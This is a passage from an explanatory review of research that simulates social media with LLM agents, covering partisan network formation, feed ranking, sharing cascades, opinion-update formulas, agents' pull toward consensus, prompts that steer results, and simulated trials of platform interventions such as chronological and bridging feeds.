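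| Gap between conservatives and liberals in exposure to conservatives | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

If the two parties are equal in size, subtracting 1 from the first row gives the E-I index, which is about −0.82, −0.66 and −0.47 for the three networks. The Twitter figure, which again comes from people who followed politicians, may be too high. The other five LLMs produced even more partisan networks. GPT-4o and the larger Llama model produced no cross-party friendships, and each of their networks split in two.

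To test whether party was a proxy for other traits, such as race, that differ between the parties' supporters, Chang and colleagues shuffled the traits so that party no longer correlated with any of the others. Political homophily remained by far the strongest. Adding interests did not help, because the LLM had generated them and they were political too. It assigned the interest "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans. Homophily by race and religion seemed weaker in the LLMs' networks than in real ones, so prompting the models to give less weight to similarity in general would not fix the problem.

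In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with three sizes of GPT-4.1, four languages and four cultural settings, making 192 networks in all. Party again mattered most in most conditions, except when a single prompt generated the whole network. In that case age usually mattered most, and same-party ties fell to 1.61 times the chance level. That is still above the 1.40 on Twitter, though the two populations have different mixes of parties. Chang and colleagues got their least realistic network shapes with this method, so a builder who adopts it to reduce partisanship may end up with a less realistic network shape.

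The choice of model and language also changed who befriended whom. Prompting in Hindi sharply changed how much religion mattered, even though the people and the American setting stayed the same. Networks from the smallest GPT-4.1 model differed from those of the larger two on 19% to 24% of all possible ties. The larger two differed from each other on only 9% to 10%, and Kilaru and colleagues suggest that one could replace the other. That seems generous, because most possible ties in these networks don't exist. Two unrelated networks that each contained a tenth of the possible ties would differ on just 18% of them.

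These results fit Michailidis and colleagues' finding that party labels in profiles drive whom agents follow. Researchers testing whether a feed creates echo chambers therefore need to report how segregated the network was before the feed was introduced.

### One agent's turn

Once the ties between agents are in place, the three simulators introduced above differ in how they determine which agents are active, what those agents see and what they can do.

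| | OASIS | Y Social | MIDSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is awake | Each agent has its own probability for every hour of the day | A fixed share of all agents, which varies by hour | Active accounts are more likely to be online |
| Length of a step | 3 minutes | 1 hour | Short at first, then longer |
| Where posts come from | Followed accounts and posts that match the agent's interests, or popular recent posts | One of five simple rules, such as newest first | Followed accounts, notifications, recommendations and search |
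| What agents may do | 21 actions, including muting and disliking | Nine, including sharing real news and doing nothing | Browse, pass on, write, interact with others, keep following a topic |

Yang and colleagues' simulation reproduced the spread of real posts better when they estimated each agent's hourly probability of being active from the real user's past posts than when they set every probability to 1. MIDSim uses shorter time steps at the start because interest in an event usually surges early. Each step lasts about five times as long as the one before, so the last of the eight steps covers about 80% of the whole period.

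In its version of X, OASIS ranks posts from followed accounts by likes. It finds other posts by comparing them with the agent's profile and recent activity, and takes account of how new they are and how many followers the author has. Its version of Reddit ranks posts with a formula that Reddit has made public:

Score = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u and d are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds and t₀ is a fixed date in 2005. Among posts with more upvotes than downvotes, having ten times as many net votes adds one point, the same as being 12.5 hours newer. But whether the net vote is positive or negative affects the score far more than its size does. A post with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes scores 0. For a post from 2024, one extra upvote raises the score to about +13,000, and one extra downvote lowers it to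 about −13,000. This complicates a test of herd behaviour in which Yang and colleagues started some comments and posts with a single upvote or downvote. Agents followed an initial downvote more than people had, but under this ranking the first vote may also have changed who saw the post.

The actions available to agents limit what researchers can find. In OASIS's largest experiment on its version of X, agents could follow other users but could not unfollow those they disliked.

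In OASIS, the LLM reads the feed and then chooses an action, with its reasons, whereas in Y Social it chooses before the agent has seen any post. The Y Social prompt lists the possible actions, with the instruction "Select a word randomly from the following list and write it." If the word is "read", the simulator fetches a post and prompts the LLM to decide whether the agent likes it. The resulting mix of posting, reading and sharing probably reflects which words the LLM tends to pick more than how people behave, although Rossetti and colleagues present the method as leaving each agent free to choose.

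Y Social also prompts agents to avoid excessive politeness when they comment, and lets them be controversial and provocative. In a trial that grew from 1,000 to 2,000 agents over 100 simulated days, the agents' posts often expressed anger and disapproval. Rossetti and colleagues attribute this to the agents' profiles, but the prompt had encouraged both. To measure hostility on this platform, researchers would also need to run it without those instructions.

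The simulator then has to turn the LLM's reply into an action, so most prompts ask for a fixed format, such as one word or a choice followed by a reason. LLMs sometimes refuse to answer, especially on political topics. Baumann and Starnini's agents had to answer YES or NO to sharing a post, and after five refusals in a row the simulator picked one of the two with equal probability. Where agents rarely share, this random choice is much more likely to spread the post than a proper answer is.

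Whether a feed includes strangers' posts can matter as much as who follows whom. MIDSim best predicted the total number of shares and comments on the ICLR leak when agents saw posts both from people they followed and from the platform's recommendations and search. When agents had only one of these sources, followed accounts gave better predictions on Weibo, while recommendations and search gave better ones on RedNote and Twitter. The full system's predictions were off by only 2% to 7%. However, agents checked posts from followed accounts with probability 1 on two platforms and 0.055 on Twitter. The precision of the Twitter figure suggests that Liu and colleagues fitted it to the Twitter data, which would make the accuracy there less impressive. OASIS had an average error of about 30% when tested on 198 real Twitter cascades, and its chains of reposts were too short.

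### What makes an agent respond

Most posts in a feed get no response, so small changes in how often agents respond can alter the rest of the simulation. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested three influences on whether agents respond. The study built on OASIS and modelled 558 agents on Weibo users who had discussed the AI company DeepSeek. Each agent ran on Qwen-8B and could read a post, like it, repost it or quote it with a comment.

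They first varied the number of posts in the feed from 7 to 33. The odds that an agent would respond to a given post were 0.27 times as high in the longest feed as in the shortest. But the longest feed had nearly five times as many posts, so if responses are rare, these odds imply slightly more responses per visit. The agents seem to have spread a fairly steady amount of activity over more posts, rather than responding less because of information overload. A longer feed could therefore lower the rate of engagement across party lines without making agents any less willing to engage.

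Peng and colleagues also told some agents what other users typically do. Without this information, 4.1% to 9.5% of decisions were likes and fewer than 0.2% were reposts. Likes rose to between 14.5% and 24.8% when the prompt described liking as typical, and reposts rose to between 1.6% and 5.5% when it described reposting as typical. Agents did not simply copy the stated proportions, and they still didn't respond to most posts. But a line or two in the prompt multiplied reposts at least eightfold, so the amount of sharing in a simulation is weak evidence about the platform. Peng and colleagues point out that leaving the information out doesn't make the prompt neutral, because the LLM then uses its own defaults.

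The third influence was popularity. Agents saw how many likes and shares each post already had, and they were far more likely to respond to popular posts. The researchers controlled the other two influences but not this one. Every agent ran on the same LLM, so a post that appealed to one agent would probably appeal to the next, whatever its counts. To test whether the counts themselves drew responses, a researcher would have to give identical posts different counts.

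Agents can also stay inactive, and the feed affects how often they do. Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, modelled 100 agents on Twitter users from the 2020 American election, 73 of them Republican and 27 Democratic. In each of ten rounds, an agent could write a post, reshare one or stay inactive. With a feed that matched their preferences, agents reshared 50.6% of the time and stayed inactive 10.5% of the time. With random feeds, they wrote their own posts about 90% of the time, reshared about 8% of the time and stayed inactive between 1.6% and 2.5% of the time.

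The higher inactivity with a well-matched feed is surprising. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that the recommender sometimes picked irrelevant posts, but a random feed should contain more of those. They also describe a Democratic agent who withdrew because others' views conflicted with his, but this is a single example, and such conflict should cause more withdrawal from random feeds. The comparison also uses one run with matched feeds and three with random ones. The effect on resharing is much larger and easier to trust. Because agents mostly reshared posts they agreed with, the matched feed also produced a more segregated network of reshares without anyone having to change their mind.

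### Sharing as a threshold decision

Many older models of how posts spread give each person a threshold, such as sharing a post once a third of their contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini tested whether LLM agents follow such a rule, using Mistral 7B, a small open model. In the prompt, they described a user who tries to maximise engagement, showed a short political post and stated that m of the k peers the user follows support it. The agent then answered YES or NO to resharing. The four posts covered migration, gun rights and defunding the police.

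They asked about each combination of m and k 200 times and recorded the proportion of YES answers, f(m, k). No fixed fraction or number of contacts who had shared a post determined the answers. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent had at most a 1% chance of sharing it. When 20 of 100 had shared it, which is the same fraction, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The wording of the post mattered most when agents had few contacts. An agent had an 82% chance of sharing a post supporting gun ownership if one of its three contacts had shared it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

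To simulate a cascade, Baumann and Starnini let a few randomly chosen agents share the post first. The others decided whenever another of their contacts shared it, and an agent that said no got another chance when the next contact did. The probability that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have is therefore:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

If an agent's chance of sharing a post is 0.1 after the first contact, 0.3 after the second and 0.5 after the third, the chance that it has shared the post by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.685. Repeated exposure can therefore spread a post that most agents would not share on any one occasion.

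F can predict the size of a whole cascade without running the agents. Let s be the fraction that share at the start, and q the chance that a randomly chosen tie leads to someone who has shared. Then:

q = s + (1 − s) Σₖ wₖ A(k, q)

The weight wₖ is the chance that a tie leads to an agent with k contacts, and A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of that agent's other contacts has shared with probability q. Applying the formula repeatedly from q = 0 gives the point where the cascade stops. The method assumes that an agent's contacts rarely know each other, so it is less accurate in networks with tight friendship groups.

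These predictions closely matched simulations with 1,000 LLM agents on two random networks and a scale-free one, including the sudden jumps. On the sparser random network, the gun post went from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, while the other posts grew steadily as more agents shared at the start. The match is unsurprising, because the agents had no memory or individual profiles and the formula used their measured answers to the same prompt. The failure of simpler predictions is more informative. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the answers over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predicted cascade size on the scale-free network was off by an average of 17% to 38% of the population. They could not correct the error from the shape of the network alone, because the error also depended on the post. Measuring the full response took about two million queries per post.

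People may not behave like these agents. On Skype, the fraction of contacts needed for someone to adopt a feature did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had. On Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any given message because many other messages competed for their attention. The agents saw one post at a time, so posts did not compete in this way. The prompt also treated sharing as support, so agents could not share a post to mock it. Because the agents had no political leanings, the study can predict how far a partisan post spreads but not whether it stays within one political side.

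### How messages change as agents rewrite them

Agents can repost a message unchanged, but they also quote, comment and reply in their own words, so the conversation gradually fills with text written by the LLM. Dong and Mohd-Zaid (2025), in *Simulating and Evaluating Generative Modeling and Collaborative Filtering in Complex Social Networks*, mention an earlier simulation in which GPT-3.5 Turbo altered messages before sharing them. If the alterations lean in one direction, agents far from the source will react to a different message from the one first posted.

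Agents often write similar messages. In MIDSim's test on RedNote, agents without profiles wrote comments with almost identical meanings, which scored 0.016 on a measure of variety, compared with 0.540 for real comments. Adding profiles raised the score to 0.431, but the agents' comments on one post were still mostly supportive or neutral and missed some of the opposition in the real discussion. Missing opposition may make a simulated debate look less polarised even if no agent has changed its view.

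The feed can also narrow what agents write. Ferraro and colleagues measured how similar each user's posts were to one another. The median similarity was 0.274 for real users and 0.531 for agents whose feeds matched their preferences, while agents with random feeds came closer to the real figure. An agent that mostly reads about its favourite subject keeps writing about it, and its posts then go into other agents' feeds.

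Jha, Priniski and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents*, compared this kind of drift with the behaviour of human groups. In the original experiment, people read a short account of the Fukushima nuclear disaster and earned rewards for writing the same hashtag as a partner. Agents running on four LLMs played the same game in a small-world network, and their prompts included earlier guesses by themselves and their partners. The researchers measured agreement by entropy:

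Entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the group using hashtag i. Entropy is 0 when everyone uses the same hashtag and rises as the group divides among more hashtags. In human groups, it fell steadily as they played. It fell more slowly among Gemma and Qwen agents, stayed about level among Llama agents, and rose among DeepSeek agents. Most models' hashtags also became less like the human ones over time. People wrote about causes and effects, such as the earthquake and the displacement of residents, whereas the agents nearly always named the disaster itself.

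The prompt may partly explain the failure to agree. Its instructions were that agents could reuse their previous hashtag but should not always do so, which discourages a group from settling on one. A fairer test would drop that sentence. The shape of the network could also matter. In an earlier experiment that Jha and colleagues describe, groups of people consistently settled on a shared name for a face when everyone could meet everyone else, but not when they were arranged in a ring.

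In a second game, about the 2022 presidential election in the Philippines, at most half the agents in any round used the same hashtag. The most common hashtags favoured Ferdinand Marcos Jr. His position as the first candidate listed in the prompt may have contributed, as may his prominence in the LLMs' training data, since he won the real election. Separating the two causes would require reordering the list. If agents also favour whatever comes first in a feed, changing its ranking could alter what they write about without changing what they believe.

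## How an agent's opinion is made to change

An agent's opinion changes only at a step called the belief update, however many posts the agent reads. For about fifty years, modellers used short formulas for this step, but researchers now often use an LLM. The formulas are still the usual standard of comparison, and their assumptions are explicit, unlike an LLM's.

### Three numerical rules

Ana, an invented user, has an opinion on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour). She started at −2 and is now at −1. Today she hears from Ben, at 0, and Cleo, at +2.

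In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed that people average the opinions around them, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at time t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight i gives to j. Each person's weights add up to 1. With equal weights, Ana moves to (−1 + 0 + 2)/3, or +0.33, so one conversation moves her across the neutral point. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, repeated averaging brings the whole group to one opinion.

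The Friedkin–Johnsen rule, from 1990, adds an attachment to one's first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = g Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − g) xᵢ(0)

The number g, between 0 and 1, measures how open the person is to influence. If g is 0.5, Ana's new opinion is half of +0.33 plus half of −2, or −0.83. Under this rule, people's opinions settle at different values, and more of the original disagreement remains when g is small.

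Under bounded confidence, which Deffuant and colleagues introduced in 2000, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. If the distance between i and j is at most ε, then:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

With ε = 1.5 and μ = 0.5, Ana moves halfway towards Ben and ends at −0.5. Cleo's opinion is too far from Ana's to affect her. When ε is small, a population splits into separate clusters, each with its own consensus.

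All three rules ignore the tone of a message, and none can make anyone more extreme than the opinions that go into the formula. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, points out that an average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged, so under DeGroot's rule the gap between the two most extreme members can never grow. A group therefore cannot talk itself into a position more radical than any member held at the start.

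### What the LLM does instead

Wang and colleagues stay fairly close to bounded confidence. Each day, an agent hears only from neighbours whose stance is within 2 points of its own on a scale from −2 to +2. At the end-of-day review, the LLM returns a written opinion and a number on the same scale. The researchers set the 2-point confidence threshold, so the LLM interprets the messages but does not choose them. The new number also determines whom the agent hears from next, so one odd rating can change its later contacts.

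Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues use words instead of numbers in the prompt. At each step the simulator picks one agent, favouring the more active ones, and the LLM writes a post of one to three sentences that fits the agent's stance. The LLM then updates each recipient separately, choosing among the eleven verbal stances, which are 0.2 apart on the scale. Stubbornness has five levels, the highest being "very set in your view and rarely change it". Only an agent's stance carries over between steps. The agents have no memory, so an agent insulted ten times by the same neighbour has no record of the earlier insults when it receives the tenth.

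Opinions and ties change together in the design of Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*. They begin with a version of DeGroot's rule:

Oᵢ(t+1) = Oᵢ(t) + average over neighbours j of f(Oⱼ, Oᵢ)

If f is a weight times the difference between the two opinions, this is ordinary averaging. Gu and colleagues replace f with an LLM that reads the users' recent posts, for instance the last ten. A randomly chosen user sees a few posts, and the LLM writes a new one that reflects the user's updated opinion. The LLM then rates the user's compatibility with others from 0 to 1. Higher compatibility between two users makes a new follow more likely and an unfollow less likely.

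In a trial about COVID-19 vaccines, whether the agents polarised depended on the model they ran on. ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters, while Gemini agents drifted towards a mostly favourable consensus. The rewiring rule is also an assumption about how people behave. If users tend to drop those who disagree with them, and some disagreement remains, the network will become more segregated. Because stances and ties change at the same time, the final clusters don't show whether users persuaded their contacts or replaced them. Running the simulation once with fixed ties and once with fixed stances would separate these two effects.

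Gu and colleagues also started simulations from real Twitter data on vaccines and on the war in Ukraine, and compared six LLMs with an older equation-based model. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that the LLMs were clearly better. The equation-based model exaggerated the division into communities in the Ukraine network, but its clustering coefficient there (0.072) was closer to the real value (0.085) than any LLM's. This coefficient measures how often a user's contacts are also connected to each other. On the vaccine network, the equation-based model's coefficient was closer to the real value than those of four of the six LLMs.

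A researcher can also leave out the belief update and freeze all stances, as in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. A score labelled polarisation can still change a lot. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) shifted their polarisation measures without changing any agent's stance, by changing how many ties joined like-minded agents and which agents occupied the hubs.

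### Comparing LLM updates with the formulas

If an LLM agent updated its opinion simply by averaging, a formula would take less computation and be easier to inspect. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues therefore tested whether LLM agents respond to factors that the formulas leave out.

In the first experiment, two blocks of 20 agents held opposite stances, −1 and +1. The probability of a tie was always 0.04 between blocks, but within a block it was 0.1, 0.5 or 1, which gave three networks. DeGroot's rule ends in consensus in all three. Under Friedkin–Johnsen, the expected polarisation does not depend on the number of ties within blocks, and under bounded confidence with a threshold below 2, the blocks ignore each other. With GPT-4.1-mini, polarisation changed differently over 100 steps in each network.

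This comparison is somewhat unfair to DeGroot's rule, because it compares the rule's final outcome with how the LLM agents' opinions change over time. An agent has on average 0.8 ties to the other block and between 1.9 and 19 to its own, so the other block makes up about 30% of its contacts in the sparsest network and 4% in the densest. Agents that averaged their contacts' opinions would also converge much more slowly in the dense network, and a plot of the first 100 steps would show this.

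The effect of wording is harder to reproduce with a formula. A sender at +0.6 praised remote work to recipients at −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. Half of the 120 trials used a neutral post, and the other half used the same post with one sentence added: "Honestly, anyone who thinks otherwise just isn't paying attention." The neutral post moved recipients towards the sender by an average of 0.23, and the aggressive one by 0.06. The share of recipients who moved towards the sender was 53% with the neutral post and 27% with the aggressive one.

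However, the update prompt already describes this reaction. It lists "pushback" as a possible response, especially to a post that feels "extreme, preachy, or dismissive", and the added sentence is plainly dismissive. The experiment shows that the LLM can recognise a dismissive post and apply the description. To find out whether it would resist such a post without that description, the researchers would have to delete the line and repeat the trials.

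The same doubt applies to their broader measurements. Agents were most likely to change their stance when the sender's opinion was 0.4 to 0.6 away from their own, and much less likely when the two were at opposite extremes, which looks like a softer form of bounded confidence. But the prompt also describes persuasion as especially likely when a post's view is close to the reader's. After reading a post from the other side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. No averaging rule could produce that result, but again the prompt had offered it as an option.

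Wang and colleagues ran their LLM agents alongside two of the formulas for 30 simulated days. The table shows how the variance of opinions changed on each kind of network.

| Update rule | Small-world | Scale-free | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedkin–Johnsen | −0.240 | −0.227 | −0.221 |
| Bounded confidence | −0.219 | +0.238 | +0.002 |
| LLM | +0.584 | +0.584 | +0.936 |

They regard the rise in polarisation under the LLM as a sign of accuracy, because polarisation tends to grow alongside echo chambers in reality. But the comparison included no data from people, so this reasoning is circular. The formulas also produced echo chambers of a kind, since neighbours became more alike under all three rules. On the small-world network, the increase was larger under Friedkin–Johnsen (+0.576) than under the LLM (+0.400). However, the formulas mostly failed to increase disagreement across the whole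 population.

### The pull towards agreement

Other researchers have found that LLM agents agree too easily. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential experiment that gave ten agents different backgrounds and opinions spread evenly from −2 to +2. At each of 100 steps, one random agent wrote a tweet and another described its reaction, which a separate model converted into a number. The 15 topics all had a known answer, such as whether global warming is real. The researchers presented each one both as a true claim and as a false claim.

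The agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, moved towards the truth whatever role they were playing. Even when all ten began by strongly agreeing that global warming was a hoax, their average score fell from +2 to −1.3. Agents that never talked to one another and only answered the same question repeatedly also drifted towards the facts, so persuasion was not the main cause. Chuang and colleagues conclude that such agents are poor stand-ins for people who resist a scientific consensus. They suspect that the drift comes from the training that makes chatbots helpful and accurate.

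A pull towards the truth and a pull towards one another can look the same in a chart of opinions. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, separates them by starting groups from different average opinions. If the LLM's own answer is p, the group's final average is:

Final average = (1 − k) × starting average + k × p

When k is 0, the agents average their opinions, so the result depends on where they start. When k is 1, they reach the model's answer from any starting point. Yang tested four leading models of mid-2026 on a scale from 0 to 100. On debatable questions such as nuclear power and remote work, the average opinion stayed within about 1.5 points of its starting value for all four models. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 began at an average of about 48 and ended near 2. GPT-5.5 groups behaved similarly, but Gemini 3.5 Flash groups still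 averaged their opinions and ended undecided.

The model's own answer may be wrong. Dhayalkar measured how eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters revised their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then applied the measured responses to simulated populations of 10,000. With four of the models, populations became confident of false claims because a small tendency to agree accumulated over many rounds. If average confidence rises by 0.01 each round, a population that starts at 0.30 reaches certainty after 70 rounds.

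Dhayalkar found that the network explained almost none of the variation in where populations ended up, but in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents agreed sooner and more closely when they had more connections. Both findings can hold if the network mainly affects how fast a group agrees and the model affects what it agrees on. The second study, too, traced what agents agreed on to biases that the LLM had acquired in training, which varied by topic.

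Some of this influence may not be social. In Yang's experiment, agents moved almost equally far towards a neighbour's opinion and an impersonal number. Conversation also doesn't make all agents converge. In written discussions among six agents, groups running on Claude and GPT-5.5 ended within about 5 points of agreement, while groups running on DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen remained 59 to 76 points apart. Yet when agents saw only one neighbour's number, DeepSeek agents had moved the most and Claude agents the least. A builder therefore can't predict how a group will behave from how an agent responds to one neighbour.

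### Putting disagreement back

To stop their agents converging, Chuang and colleagues instructed them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. The weak instruction was to be "more likely to believe information that supports your beliefs". The strong one was to believe only such information and "completely dismiss" the rest. The table shows final opinions, averaged over the 15 topics. Opinions started with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1.49.

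| Instruction | False claims: average | False claims: spread | True claims: average | True claims: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak bias | −0.96 | 0.87 | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong bias | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Chuang and colleagues describe the result as fragmentation, in line with older models. But under the strong instruction, opinions on true claims had almost the same average and spread as at the start. The agents had mostly kept the opinions the researchers gave them rather than drifting apart.

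Yang found the same with five newer models and two communities that began far apart. Without special instructions, the gap between the communities shrank to 38–55% of its original size, whereas with an instruction to show confirmation bias it ended at 102–109%. None of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour without prompting, so Yang concludes that polarisation in these societies is always induced. That may be too general, because Dhayalkar observed agents moving away from their peers when using smaller models and different prompts.

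Describing agents as stubborn is a gentler way to preserve disagreement, because it does not favour either side. In Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' tests, the chance that GPT-4.1-mini would revise its stance fell from 0.72 with the most open label to 0.37 with the most stubborn. Even the most stubborn agents therefore changed their minds after more than a third of posts, although they were described as people who "rarely change" their view.

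Another solution is to go back to updating opinions outside the LLM. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents converse in ordinary language, but a formula with an explicit stubbornness setting revises their beliefs. The agents reach consensus when they all have low stubbornness, but form lasting camps when those at the two extremes have high stubbornness, with the more flexible agents in between.

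This arrangement also exposes errors that would otherwise pass for social influence. With the same formula each time, the easily influenced agents reached consensus at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 with GPT-5.4, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Claude and Llama consistently misread the stance in other agents' messages in one direction, and the errors accumulated. If the LLM had done everything in the simulation, a researcher would probably have reported the three results as different findings about society.

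### When the prompt contains the result

A simulation may reveal little if its agents polarise because their prompts tell them to dismiss opposing views. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit that in its latest version covers 576 studies of LLM societies, treats such prompting as a widespread fault. Six LLMs read the studies' prompts and judged that 50.6% of them steered agents towards the expected result. This figure is approximate, because the LLMs agreed only moderately with human judges and often objected to personality descriptions that human experts considered legitimate.

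The audit also directly tested the effect of a prompt from an earlier simulation of fake news, which instructed agents to show confirmation bias because humans often do. An average of 56% of agents believed the news with that instruction, compared with 33% without it. Agents given the instruction repeated it word for word in their reasoning before accepting the story, whereas those without it often asked for independent verification.

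Modellers can reply that every model has to assume something. DeGroot's formula also assumes averaging, and nobody objects when it produces consensus. Deleting the instruction replaces it with the LLM's defaults, which differ between models and are much harder to inspect. Nudo and colleagues draw a related contrast between the explicit rules of older models and the behaviour that LLM agents inherit from their training data. Chuang and colleagues likewise count explicit assumptions as a strength of the older models.

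*The PIMMUR Principles* accepts much of this defence. A researcher may make the agents selfish to study how selfish people share a common resource, but not to study how people in general behave. Under the audit's test, an instruction counts as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported pattern would probably disappear.

The reply therefore works for conditional claims. Chuang and colleagues had told the agents to keep their views, so they did not discover that confirmation bias sustains disagreement. They did learn that a mild instruction preserves much less disagreement than a strict one, at least with that model and wording, and the prompt had not specified this result. The reply fails when a study presents the polarisation as having emerged from the platform or the network.

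Instructions about how agents react can determine the result of a comparison between a redesigned platform and an unchanged one, even if both use the same prompt. Suppose researchers tell the agents that dismissive posts provoke resistance, and the redesign hides those posts. The redesign will probably appear to reduce polarisation because of that instruction. Similarly, a feed that shows agents opposing views will probably fail if they have been told to dismiss all such views. Researchers can check for this by rerunning both versions without the instruction, and again with its opposite. If the benefit disappears or reverses, it depended on the assumed psychology, and the case for the redesign then depends on whether real people react that way.

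## Running an intervention, and what simulated trials have found

An intervention is a deliberate change to a platform or its messages. A simulated trial can test the same simulated users both with and without the change. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, including chronological feeds and fewer posts from like-minded sources, on real users. Because such trials are slow and expensive, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* compares several candidates in simulation before anyone tests them on people.

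### Designing the trial

The unchanged version, or baseline, should start from the same agents, ties and opinions as the changed one. In their October 2026 study of recommendations, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues gave every version within a run the same network and starting opinions, then subtracted the baseline result from each of the others. Without this pairing, differences between runs could have hidden the effects, because the final variance of opinions in the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs, larger than any effect they found.

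Changing only one thing is hard. If a platform recommends a post to extra users, they see different opinions but also read more, and either could change their minds. Testing remedies one at a time might also miss some that work only in combination.

Researchers must also decide how strong to make an intervention. Larooij and Törnberg made their interventions more extreme than a commercial platform would accept, to find the largest effect each could have. If effects grow steadily with strength, a mild version will probably fail when the extreme one does. But effects don't always grow steadily. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues varied the number of recommendations, very large numbers sometimes left opinions less divided than moderate numbers did.

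The number of runs limits how much a trial can establish. If a change has no effect, the changed version is as likely to finish above its baseline as below it. With five paired runs, all the differences will still be in the same direction by chance in one trial out of 16. With ten, this happens in one trial out of 512.

Finally, the researcher should choose the main outcome before the first run. A trial of six remedies with five measures produces 30 comparisons, so a 5% rate of false alarms would produce one or two apparent effects even if no remedy worked.

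### Six changes to one platform

Larooij and Törnberg's trial follows that design. They ran a platform of 500 agents for 10,000 steps, or about 20 turns per agent, and repeated each version five times. At each step, a randomly chosen agent running on GPT-4o-mini could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow another agent. Its feed contained five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from accounts it didn't follow.

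Four of the six changes each altered how the platform chose posts from strangers. One put the newest posts first, one demoted the most reposted, one promoted posts by political opponents, and one promoted posts that the classifier Perspective API scored highly for empathy and reasoning. The other two changes hid information from agents, either the counts of reposts and followers or the users' biographies. Larooij and Törnberg treat the effects as upper bounds on what a real platform could achieve. However, the ranking changes did not affect the five posts from followed accounts, so redesigning the whole feed could have a larger effect.

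They measured segregation with the E-I index, which converts easily into the share of ties that cross party lines:

Cross-party share = (1 + E-I) / 2

The baseline index averaged −0.84, so about 8% of ties crossed party lines. Promoting empathy and reasoning ("bridging") gave −0.74, or about 13%. This was the largest improvement of the six changes, but the network remained heavily segregated. Agents also followed fewer accounts under bridging. If the index covers all ties, the average agent gained about 0.2 ties to opponents and lost about 1.2 ties to its own side.

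Even this improvement is uncertain. One of the five baseline runs also scored −0.74, while the other four scored between −0.84 and −0.89. If the bridging runs varied as much as the baseline runs, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. With six remedies in the trial, the probability that at least one would differ this much from the baseline by chance is closer to 15%.

The effects on attention were much clearer. The table shows averages over five runs.

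| Version | Most followers of one agent | Most reposts of one post | Average followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 203 | 243 | 6.9 |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | 6.9 |
| Popular posts demoted | 132 | 121 | 7.4 |
| Opponents' posts promoted | 188 | 181 | 6.9 |
| Empathy and reasoning promoted | 168 | 180 | 5.9 |
| Counts hidden | 190 | 169 | 8.4 |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 | 6.1 |

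In the baseline, the top tenth of agents had 75% to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts. Putting the newest posts first reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Demoting popular posts had a similar but smaller effect. Bridging slightly increased inequality, because a few posts with high scores received much of the attention. Hiding the counts made agents repost and follow more, apparently because they could no longer skip accounts with few followers.

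The third outcome was whether strong partisans attracted more attention than moderates. They did in the baseline, but only slightly. Partisanship had a correlation of 0.11 with followers and 0.09 with reposts, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation in either. Bridging substantially weakened these correlations, and the chronological feed strengthened them. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more in a feed without a popularity ranking.

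The correlation may also have risen for a simpler, statistical reason. The popularity ranking gave a few agents enormous followings, partly by luck, and this variation obscured other influences on follower numbers. Without the ranking, the same small advantage for partisans would produce a higher correlation, even if partisans had gained no followers. Comparing the average followings of partisans and moderates in each version would show whether the partisans' advantage had grown.

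Promoting opponents' posts had little effect on any outcome. Agents saw more posts from the other side but still engaged mainly with their own. The agents' profiles may explain this as well as the platform does. When Michailidis and colleagues cut the partisan sentences from the profiles, cross-party ties became much more common under this kind of feed.

All these outcomes concern ties and attention, not changed minds, and the trial didn't measure hostility either.

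### How much the ranking contributes

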